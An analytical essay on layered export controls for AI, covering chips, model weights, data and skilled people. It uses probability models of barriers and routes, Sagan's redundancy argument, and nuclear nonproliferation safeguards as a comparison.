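# Controlling AI through chips, model weights, data and people together

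## AI's inputs and how governments control them

AI export controls are government rules on who may obtain what is needed to build and run advanced artificial intelligence. The best known are US controls on chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS (2023) tightened the rules a year later and restated their purpose, which was to limit China's ability to modernise its armed forces. Developers also need data, algorithms and people who know how to combine them, and the finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Governments have therefore begun to add controls on these other inputs, or to consider adding them. A layered regime is a set of controls on different inputs, run together for one purpose.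 Whether such a regime works better than chip controls alone is an open question.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any developer can build at the time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three technical inputs to AI (compute, data and algorithms) and the people who work on them.

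Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, thousands of which work together in large data centers. Data is the text, images and human demonstrations from which a model learns. Algorithms determine how the model is built and how it learns, and a better algorithm gets more ability from the same chips and data. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a new idea, developed with roughly the compute and data that others already had. Skilled people supply such ideas, as well as know-how, the practical knowledge of how to build something, which they have only partly written down.

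Training turns all of this into model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Weights are technically an output, but they are the most useful input for anyone who wants the model's abilities without developing them, since whoever holds a copy can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

For a government, these inputs differ mainly in how easy they are to control. Sastry and colleagues rated each on whether an outsider can detect it, whether its holder can exclude others from it, and whether a regulator can count it. They did not rate how easily each can be copied, but their discussion supports the entries in the last column.

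| | Detectable | Excludable | Countable | Copyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | No |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | No, but they move and teach |
| Model weights | Low | Medium | Low | Yes, and each copy works |

Some inputs are easier to control than others largely because they are harder to copy. A chip can do only a limited amount of work per second, so one actor's use of it keeps another out, and the owner can cut off an unwanted user by disconnecting the machine. By contrast, taking down a paper or dataset doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA. People are harder still to measure, because a head count is a poor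 measure of what they can do, and the usual measures of ability, such as citation counts, favour older researchers and vary by field.

These judgements are coarse, and the people who made them were arguing for compute as the input to control. The "medium" rating for excluding others from model weights also covers two quite different conditions. A developer can shut out nearly everyone by keeping its weights on well-guarded servers, but once it publishes them, it can no longer shut anyone out.

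### The original case for chips

Compute was also attractive as a point of control in 2024 because its supply depended on very few firms. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Rivals could not quickly build substitutes for any of these products.

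Their argument was roughly that the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, and that compute on that scale is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. A government that controls a few points in the supply chain can therefore see who is able to build such models and withhold the means from some of them. They thought rules on the use of finished models would come too late, because a single copy runs on relatively little hardware and an attacker who stole one would ignore the rules. They preferred to act upstream, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does when it regulates the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

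By then BIS had been restricting chips for sixteen months, so the paper explained and extended an existing policy more than it proposed a new one. It also described the policy's limits. An operator might put a data center underground, and even when a data center is visible, outside observers can't tell what its chips are computing. Better algorithms and hardware would let more actors reach a given capability, and some dangerous specialised models already need little compute. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle, to evade and eventually to build their own supply chain.

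### Counting chips

US rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip can handle numbers in several formats, which use 4, 8, 16 or more bits for each number, and it works faster on the shorter ones. For each format, multiply the number of bits by the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second. The TPP is the highest result:

TPP = max over formats of (bits per number × trillions of operations per second)

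One example is the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022 and which powered much of the AI boom that followed. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, the chip performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by 8, the bit length, gives a TPP of about 15,800. The later H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so its TPP is the same.

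Because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, the choice of format has almost no effect on it. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, as Del Sozzo et al. (2026) note in a study of two decades of Nvidia chips. Newer chips can be exceptions. Nvidia's B300 runs at 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8 bits but 14,000 trillion with 4, so its TPP is 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4. IFP warn that the 4-bit figure can exaggerate the newer chip's advantage, because at the end of 2025 developers were not yet known to be using the extra 4-bit speed in training.

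Thresholds in TPP decide which chips need a licence. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the October 2023 rules required a regular licence for certain destinations if a data-center chip had a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with high enough performance per square millimetre. Officials probably wanted the lower figure because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Manufacturers design chips to fall just below the thresholds. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, and IFP's figure for its speed gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lighter form of control begins for chips with lower performance per square millimetre. The US government later required a licence for the H20 anyway. A regulator can also add up the TPP of many chips to set a limit for a whole data center.

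### The legal tools

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The standard officials use to judge applications matters as much as the list of controlled items. By CSET's reading of the 2023 rules, BIS would probably refuse a licence to send an H100 to China or to the Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, a Chinese company, but would probably approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company. In January 2026 BIS (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, if the applicant meets certain conditions. This weakened the control considerably, even though the chips stayed on the list.

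An end-use control is a licence requirement based on what someone will do with an item, and not only on where it is going. It usually depends on what the exporter knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that under US rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the item will be put to the controlled use. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. The newest American example, from November 2026, covers chips bound for data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it what lawyers call an is-informed letter.

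US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's own country, known as a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) applies this rule to technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not to object code, the form that machines run. A Californian company that shows controlled source code to a visiting Chinese engineer has exported it to China. Showing the code to an engineer who is a US permanent resident or naturalised citizen does not count as an export, according to the guidance in BIS's *Deemed exports*.

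Other tools work directly on places and people. A security standard lists what a facility's operator must do to protect what is inside, such as guarding the building, defending the network and limiting who can copy a file. A government can make compliance a condition of a licence. Staff vetting checks a person's background and connections before an employer grants access to sensitive material. An exit ban keeps know-how at home by forbidding the person who has it to leave the country. It is the bluntest way to do so, and liberal states have little room to use it. Sastry and colleagues thought that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit most governance of talent.

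### Three different aims

People arguing about these tools often conflate three aims that call for different controls: denying advanced AI to a rival state, preventing theft or misuse, and pacing development everywhere.

The stated aim of the American chip rules is denial. The government wants a large state with its own companies, engineers and money to have less AI capability, or to get it later. Compute matters most for denial, together with the equipment and know-how for making chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* observes that China has advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and human capital, which leaves compute as one of the few inputs that are both scarce and open to outside control. Model weights come next, because anyone who steals a copy can use the model without having to train it.

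Chip controls do little to prevent theft or misuse by adversaries such as criminal groups, employees with a grudge or foreign intelligence services. Preventing these depends on controlling the weights, the unpublished algorithms and the people with access to either. Controls on users also matter. American Action Forum reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the US company Anthropic, citing their ability to help with cyberattacks and a reported way to bypass their safeguards.

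Pacing means slowing frontier AI development for everyone, including a government's domestic companies. Compute again matters most, but here the total amount and how its owners use it matter rather than who has it. Algorithms come next, because research that reduces the compute needed for training weakens any limit on compute. Securing model weights does almost nothing to slow the frontier, except by stopping laggards from catching up through theft. Pacing by agreement also requires each party to be able to check that the others comply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty hardware mechanisms for doing this and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chip, are the least developed.

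Denial and pacing can conflict. When BIS defended its chip controls in 2023, it cited a statute under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology. In January 2026, it justified looser treatment of the H200 by citing the benefits of American leadership in AI. A policy of that kind protects fast development at home, so it may achieve its goal and still do nothing to address the concern that the whole field is moving too quickly.

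### Why chips alone came to seem too little

Some of the dissatisfaction with chip controls concerns how governments control compute and has little bearing on other inputs. Companies that are barred from buying a chip can still rent one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips once sales to China became difficult, as data centers in those countries offered the computing power to Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised for years that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. Ansari adds that the controls assume someone can verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and detect its diversion through third countries, but the rules provide no means of doing either. These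 are good reasons to widen controls on compute and enforce them better, but not yet reasons for a layered regime.

Developers can now get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes an amount of compute comparable to a small training run. The paper concludes that thresholds based on training compute remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own. That is a serious problem for regulations that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, but less of one for export controls, because the extra computation runs on the same chips those controls restrict.

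The case for controlling other inputs is that people can obtain capable models without large numbers of advanced chips. Chinese developers have built capable models with restricted compute, partly through greater efficiency. A thief can take a model's weights. A competitor can acquire some of a better model's abilities by training its own model on the better one's outputs, which is known as distillation. Better chip tracking would not stop any of these, because none requires as much compute as the original developer needed.

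### What it would mean to do better

Few people now claim that controls can stop a determined state. The American Action Forum concludes that Cold War restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc, which the United States and its allies coordinated through a committee, delayed acquisition but did not prevent it. Controls on chips, model weights, data and people together should therefore be judged against chip controls alone. They work better if, for the same burden, they delay the target longer or make it less likely to acquire the capability. That burden includes government spending on enforcement, companies' compliance costs and lost sales, and researchers' loss of openness.

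Combining controls is better than relying on one only if the combination achieves more for the same cost. Suppose that chip controls delay a rival by two years, and that adding a programme to secure model weights raises the delay to two and a half. If spending the same money on more chip inspectors would have raised it to three, then chip controls alone were the better choice. An added control may also achieve nothing, if the target still has another open route to the capability.

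Which measure to use depends on the aim. Delay suits denial and pacing, because the rival will probably get the capability eventually. The chance of acquisition suits preventing theft, because one success is enough and a stolen copy cannot be recovered. Both are hard to observe, so analysts usually report something easier to measure. IFP, for example, estimates that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, and that unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut this to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The range is wide because it depends on Chinese demand and on which number format developers use. Even a precise ratio would measure only chips, and converting it into months of delay would require estimating how much those chips matter once a rival has good algorithms, skilled people and perhaps a copy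 of somebody else's weights.

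## When a second control adds protection

A second control can fail to add protection because the actor it targets has another way to get what it wants, or because whatever defeats the first control also defeats the second. A route is one complete way for an actor to obtain a controlled capability, such as buying chips, renting them or copying a model. A barrier is anything on a route that may stop the actor. How much protection a second control adds depends largely on whether it puts another barrier on a route that already has one or obstructs a different route.

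### Several barriers on one route

Suppose a thief who wants a model's weights must first break into the developer's network and then move a very large file out of it unnoticed. If p1 is the chance of passing the first barrier, p2 the chance of passing the second, and so on, then

P(passes all) = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

If barriers are independent, passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. A thief with a 0.2 chance of passing each of two barriers then has a 0.04 chance of passing both. A third independent barrier with the same 0.2 chance lowers that to 0.008.

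Engineers call this approach defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends it for general-purpose AI, so that if one layer fails others still work, but considers it unlikely to be sufficient on its own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a paper on techniques for making AI systems safe, shows how combining techniques can reduce risk. If five independent techniques each have a 0.01 chance of failing, and disaster requires all five to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. However, the paper mainly examines whether real techniques fail independently.

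Even when barriers are fully independent, each new one removes less risk than the one before. In the thief's case, the second barrier reduced the risk by 0.16 and the third by only 0.032. Once a route is well guarded, money is usually better spent elsewhere.

### Separate routes

Separate routes work the other way, because the actor needs only one of them. If q1, q2 and so on are the chances of success on each route, and the routes are independent, then

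P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q2)...(1 − qn)

In an invented example, an actor has a 0.3 chance of succeeding by buying chips, 0.6 by renting them and 0.5 by copying a model. The chance that all three attempts fail is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.86. A government can halve the chance of success on any route it chooses. The table shows the results for an actor who tries all three routes and for one who tries only the most promising route.

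| Control added (invented figures) | Actor tries all three routes | Actor tries only the best route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Halve buying | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Halve copying | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Halve renting | 0.755 | 0.50 |
| Halve renting and copying | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Halve all three | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A control that halves the chance of buying chips adds very little protection overall, even though it works very well against buying itself. It makes a difference only when renting and copying would both have failed, which has a chance of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The control cuts the chance of buying by 0.15, so the overall chance falls by 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. It does nothing against the actor who tries only the best route, since that actor would rent anyway.

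The fifth row is the best argument for a layered regime. Against the actor who takes the best route, a control on copying achieves nothing alone, and a control on renting lowers the chance by 0.10. Together they lower it by 0.30. Such controls are complementary, meaning that they achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, so a poor result from one control tried alone doesn't prove that it is useless. But adding more controls doesn't always help. In the last row, halving the chance of buying as well makes no difference to this actor, who can still rent with a chance of 0.3.

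If the aim is delay, the same figures can be treated as yearly chances of success. If the yearly chance is a constant P, the average wait is 1/P years. The actor who tries only the best route would wait an average of about 1.7 years without added controls, 2 years with the control on renting, and 3.3 years with controls on both renting and copying.

The two columns simplify the real routes. An actor with a fixed budget who tries all three may do each one badly and end up somewhere between the columns. The routes also provide different things, since a buyer of chips can train new models but a thief gets a single model that will become outdated. How far what one route provides can make up for the lack of another depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input replaces another in producing the same result.

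### Weakest links and best shots

Economists studied a version of this problem when they asked how communities pay for things that benefit everyone. They usually assumed that the total was the sum of members' contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) considered two other rules. The community gets only the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, as when each member looks after one link of a chain, and only the largest under the best-shot rule.

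Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the rules with city walls. If attackers can choose where to climb, the wall's lowest point determines whether the city holds, so protection follows the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, protection follows the best shot. Separate routes resemble the weakest-link case. Barriers on one route resemble the best-shot case when the same ability gets an attacker past all of them, because anyone who can climb the highest wall can climb the rest. Independent barriers protect better than that because each gives the defender another chance to stop the attacker.

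Hirshleifer himself asked whether people would contribute enough, and found that the shortfall tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and larger under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a member who neglects one link can't rely on somebody else's stronger link to make up for it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play these games one after another, and the results strongly supported the theory.

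That is encouraging for controls that need several governments or companies to cooperate, but only up to a point. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection for everyone. When costs differ, adding more parties makes the system less reliable, because one of them is likely to have especially high costs. For example, if ten companies hold models of similar ability, a thief will target the company with the most careless security.

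Varian also finds that making each party pay for any failure doesn't generally produce the right level of effort in a weakest-link system. A standard of due care does better. Under that rule, a party that meets the standard owes nothing if the system fails, and a party that falls short pays for the others' losses. This is an argument for setting a minimum security standard for every company that holds valuable weights, rather than only penalising the company that loses them. His model assumes that a court knows the right standard, which is a strong assumption for AI security.

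### When barriers fail together

The low risk calculated for defence in depth assumes that the controls fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event or weakness that disables several controls at once. For example, one employee might be able to open both barriers meant to stop a thief.

Keep the thief's chance at each barrier at 0.2, but suppose that half of it comes from a corrupt employee who opens everything. With a chance of 0.1 the thief has such an accomplice. In the other 0.9 of cases each barrier fails separately, with a chance of about 0.11, so that the total for each barrier is still 0.2. The chance of passing both is then

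0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.11

The chance that both barriers fail was 0.04 when they were independent. When they share a weakness, adding a third barrier with the same weakness lowers the chance that all of them fail only to about 0.10, and adding more such barriers can't bring it below that. If the accomplice accounts for the whole 0.2, the second barrier adds no protection. In every case, an inspector who tested either barrier separately would find a failure rate of 0.2, so testing controls one at a time can't show how well they work together.

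Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes between failures that spread from one component to another and failures with a common outside cause. Some remedies work against both. In a presentation for NASA, Jones (2025) recommends components that use different technologies, come from different manufacturers, sit in separate locations, and share no control or power. Jones warns that they may still have vulnerabilities in common. For AI, this suggests that two controls will protect better if different offices enforce them using different records than if both rely on what the same customer writes on a form.

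### Sagan's warning about redundancy

A second barrier can also do harm. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes.

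Sagan's first reason was that an extra component can itself cause a common failure. He used the example of aircraft engines. Another engine can keep a plane in the air when the rest have stopped, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine fails with chance f, a plane with n engines is lost with a chance of

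1 − (1 − 0.4f)^n + (0.6f)^n

If f is 0.1, an invented figure far above the real one, the chance of losing the plane is 0.10 with one engine, 0.082 with two and 0.115 with three. A plane with three engines is then more dangerous than a plane with one. Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it chose two engines for the 777. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because each new recruit might be working for the attackers.

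The second reason, social shirking, applies to people but not to equipment such as backup engines. A guard who knows that colleagues are also watching may watch less carefully. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at the company that made its boosters dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that each critical joint had a second rubber seal. The cold had weakened both seals. The designer Don Norman added in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that the most dedicated employees will get round any measure that stops them working, for instance by propping open a locked door.

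All of this could happen in a layered AI regime. Every new inspection programme gives more people access to sensitive facilities. A developer might spend less on guarding its weights if it believes thieves won't have the chips to use them. A government with a new rule on rented computing might feel free to sell more chips. Engineers who find a secure network too slow will probably look for a way around it.

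Sagan's argument doesn't establish how likely any of this is. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted it as a warning but pointed out that its results depended on assumptions nobody had public data for. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead had each additional guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force's peak effectiveness is then much higher than in Sagan's model, and it eventually declines but never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force's effectiveness rises to nearly 100 per cent and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

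Bunn also gave reasons why larger forces might do better per guard. Guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. He objected to treating effectiveness as a fixed number, since a force that can defeat three attackers may be hopeless against ten. The probabilities in this section's formulas likewise depend on both the barrier and the opponent. A lock on a server room may have a p of 0.01 against a petty criminal and 0.8 against an intelligence service.

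Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tried to work out which of Sagan's reasons mattered most by simulating a government that hires guards whenever security falls short. Infiltration by attackers made the policy backfire, particularly when the government hired guards faster than it could supervise them. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation alone didn't cause a backfire, but it made the system more vulnerable to one. The model was built from Sagan's hypotheses, so the results show which parts of his argument are consistent with each other, not how often these problems occur at real sites. Yellman thought Sagan's original article had exaggerated the pitfalls. Bunn suggested staging mock attacks and measuring what happens as the guard force grows, which would be a sensible way to test AI security too.

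### Three layers or three routes

These distinctions help in examining a common argument for layered AI controls. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, proposes three layers. The first is compute thresholds that limit the training of powerful models. The second is control over inference (running a finished model), including which queries people can submit and how many. The third is checks on who can reach frontier systems through the cloud. The commentary claims that circumventing all three at once is significantly harder than circumventing one or two, but it offers no calculation or case to support this.

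The claim is true of an actor who has to pass all three barriers, such as a foreign company that wants to distil an American model. The company must get an account despite identity checks, collect enough answers despite query limits, and find the compute to train its own model. If, for illustration, it has a 0.5 chance of passing each barrier and the outcomes are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.125.

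A company that trains a model without distillation faces only the first layer, so its chance of getting past the controls is 0.5. If both routes lead to a good enough model, a company that can choose will take this one, and three layers will protect no better than one. Chatham House's own leading example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that it says overcame hardware limits through better memory management and synthetic data. By that account, checks on users of American cloud services would have done little to stop DeepSeek.

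The commentary recognises that the layers depend on cooperation from allies, since circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between national rules. It also says that the controls work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. If that willingness ended, all three layers could fail together, which weakens the claim even for the actor who must get past every one.

*Beyond Training* compares twenty ways of governing inference with similar mechanisms for governing hardware. It calls nine of them parallel, meaning that a regulator could apply much the same check at either stage. For example, a cloud company can check the identity of customers who rent chips or of customers who send queries to a model. Either check gives comparable coverage if most of the activity takes place at the stage the regulator has chosen and developers can't easily shift work to the other. If they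 can, the regulator needs checks at both stages.

Three further mechanisms are layered in the taxonomy's different sense of the word, which is that they can't work without a hardware mechanism. For instance, a rule that a model may run only in certain countries needs a reliable way to tell where the chips are. Someone who can fake a chip's location defeats both the location check and the country rule, so they aren't two independent barriers, though each may be useful. The other eight mechanisms have no hardware counterpart that could replace them.

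The taxonomy also rates each mechanism against different opponents. None is adequate against a state that runs models itself, and only three offer partial protection, mainly because such a state can use its own servers and avoid the platforms where most of the controls operate. These are one researcher's judgements, though a second rater who checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. For denial, this implies that the most important target can avoid controls on cloud users and queries.

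Chip controls have an advantage here because training and inference both need chips. Suppose that all three routes in the invented example also passed through one shared barrier that halved the actor's chance of success. The chance for an actor who tries all three would fall from 0.86 to 0.43. Halving the chance on each route separately would lower it only to 0.55, because separate barriers don't block all the routes at once as a shared one does. Real chip controls come close to this only for routes that need a great deal of compute, and running a stolen model does not need that much.

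## The nuclear nonproliferation regime

Anyone who wants to build a nuclear weapon must first obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium. No amount of skill or money can replace these fissile materials, so controlling them obstructs every route to a weapon. The governments that wrote the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, relied on this. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. They also agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated organisation in Vienna, check that they keep the promise.

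Governments later added controls on equipment, know-how and people, often after an embarrassing failure. The regime is more than fifty years old, so it is the best available record of how well layered controls on a dangerous technology work.

### Accounting for fissile material

The regime's innermost layer is bookkeeping. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and reports changes in the stock, and the IAEA uses safeguards to check those reports. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, including any that the state has failed to declare.

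The IAEA plans its checks around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

Inspectors also have to notice a loss soon enough for other governments to act. The IAEA therefore estimates how long a state would need to convert each kind of material for use in a weapon. The estimates range from about a week for the most sensitive forms to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium, and the IAEA checks the sensitive forms more often. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

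At plants that process material in bulk, accountants calculate material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurement errors can make material unaccounted for (MUF) differ from zero even when the books are correct and nothing is missing. At a large plant, these errors can exceed a significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Suppose a hypothetical plant processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and its MUF has a standard error of 1 per cent of that, or 10 kg. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of years, inspectors must ignore any MUF below about 16.5 kg. Removing 8 kg would then trigger an alarm only about one time in five. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if about 33 kg, or four significant quantities, were missing.

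*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits the physicist Marvin Miller's argument that inspectors couldn't meet the IAEA's detection goals at large plants handling plutonium. Miller thought this was a serious failing because he considered the goals a fair test of whether safeguards worked. According to the paper, the goals haven't changed since he wrote, but the IAEA no longer applies them everywhere.

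### Inspections and seals

A state that wanted to cheat could also falsify its records. The glossary lists other methods, such as borrowing material from a second site during an inspection or replacing missing items with dummies. Inspectors therefore visit facilities, compare the records with what is there, and take samples for analysis. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Seals make secret removal harder and save inspectors from remeasuring everything on each visit, but they can't stop a government from taking its own material.

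The IAEA carries out nuclear verification on a modest budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots it €171.4 million in 2026, or 39 per cent of the operational regular budget of €436.1 million, and the same amount in 2027. Member states refused to raise the budget in line with prices, although the IAEA was safeguarding more material and facilities than ever. Some members also pay late. According to the EU, €124.2 million of 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid when it reviewed that year's accounts.

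In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out over 3,000 inspections and other field activities at more than 1,300 sites. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, when the number of sites was about the same. That is roughly eleven days per site.

These resources go mainly to states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states offer the IAEA a list of facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect, so its visits do not limit their arsenals. The regime aims to deny nuclear weapons to other states, and has never tried to slow the states that already had them.

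### Controls on equipment and know-how

Safeguards apply to nuclear material, but a state could import a plant and make its own material. The treaty therefore forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material involved. In 1971 a group of exporting countries began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on which goods this rule covered. The Zangger Committee's list is called a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

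India showed the limits of this arrangement in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France, a country that had not yet joined the NPT and had stayed out of the Zangger Committee. Part 1 of the group's guidelines covers nuclear material, reactors, specialised plants and related technology. It asks exporters to require physical protection and control over resale as well as safeguards. Part 2, adopted in 1992, covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The guidelines have no legal force of their own, so each government applies them through its national export law. The group makes decisions by consensus.

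Know-how is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. In the United States, the main control is Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, which requires anyone under US jurisdiction to have authorisation before helping to produce fissile material abroad, even indirectly. The regulation covers advice and training as well as documents, so an engineer who travels abroad only to answer questions may need permission. A general authorisation covers ordinary reactor work in a list of trusted countries, but help with enrichment or with separating plutonium needs specific approval whatever the country. Like the deemed-export rule for other technologies, Part 810 also applies to conversations with foreign nationals inside the United States.

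Part 810 depends heavily on honest companies asking for permission, because conversations don't pass through customs. It also applies only to people under US jurisdiction.

### Controls on people

Personnel reliability programs guard against insiders who might steal, sabotage or misuse what they work with. The US Defense Department runs one for people who handle nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department runs the Human Reliability Program for staff with access to weapons, fissile material or certain facilities. The Energy Department's program requires a high-level security clearance, yearly reassessment by supervisors, doctors and psychologists, and random drug and alcohol tests. Managers can remove someone from sensitive duties while they look into a concern, such as debt or a change in behaviour. Many sites also forbid anyone to be alone with the most sensitive items.

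These programs screen for unreliable people, which helps prevent theft and accidents. They do nothing to stop a government that has decided to build a bomb, because its weapons staff are doing what their employer wants.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of previously reliable weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which from 1994 paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre opened in Ukraine, and the US Energy Department ran its own programs. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015.

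No mass departure of Soviet weapons scientists came to light, but how much the programs contributed to this is unclear. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists in the early 2000s. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. This is some evidence that the programs worked, although scientists who sought Western grants may already have differed from their colleagues. In 2007, US congressional auditors found that more than half of the scientists in the Energy Department projects they reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons, so much of the money had gone to people with no dangerous knowledge to sell.

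### Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and correctly found that the declared material was in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret enrichment program, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors had no reason to enter those buildings because at that time they normally went only to agreed points in declared facilities.

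Supplier controls did little better. Iraq bought machine tools and components from European companies, many of which the trigger lists didn't cover, and German engineers sold it knowledge of enrichment equipment. For part of the program, Iraq used a method that the United States had developed in the 1940s and later abandoned, and exporters were not watching for it.

Iraq's program came to light because the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. With help from a defector and intelligence agencies, they found the equipment and later the documents.

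The inspectors also learned that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started preparing to take the safeguarded fuel from its research reactors for a weapon, hoping to finish before anyone could react. Inspections to account for the fuel would probably have revealed the loss eventually, but they were about six months apart. The bombing in January 1991 ended the plan.

### North Korea

North Korea signed the NPT in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Laboratory analysis of samples taken by inspectors indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that appeared to store undeclared waste.

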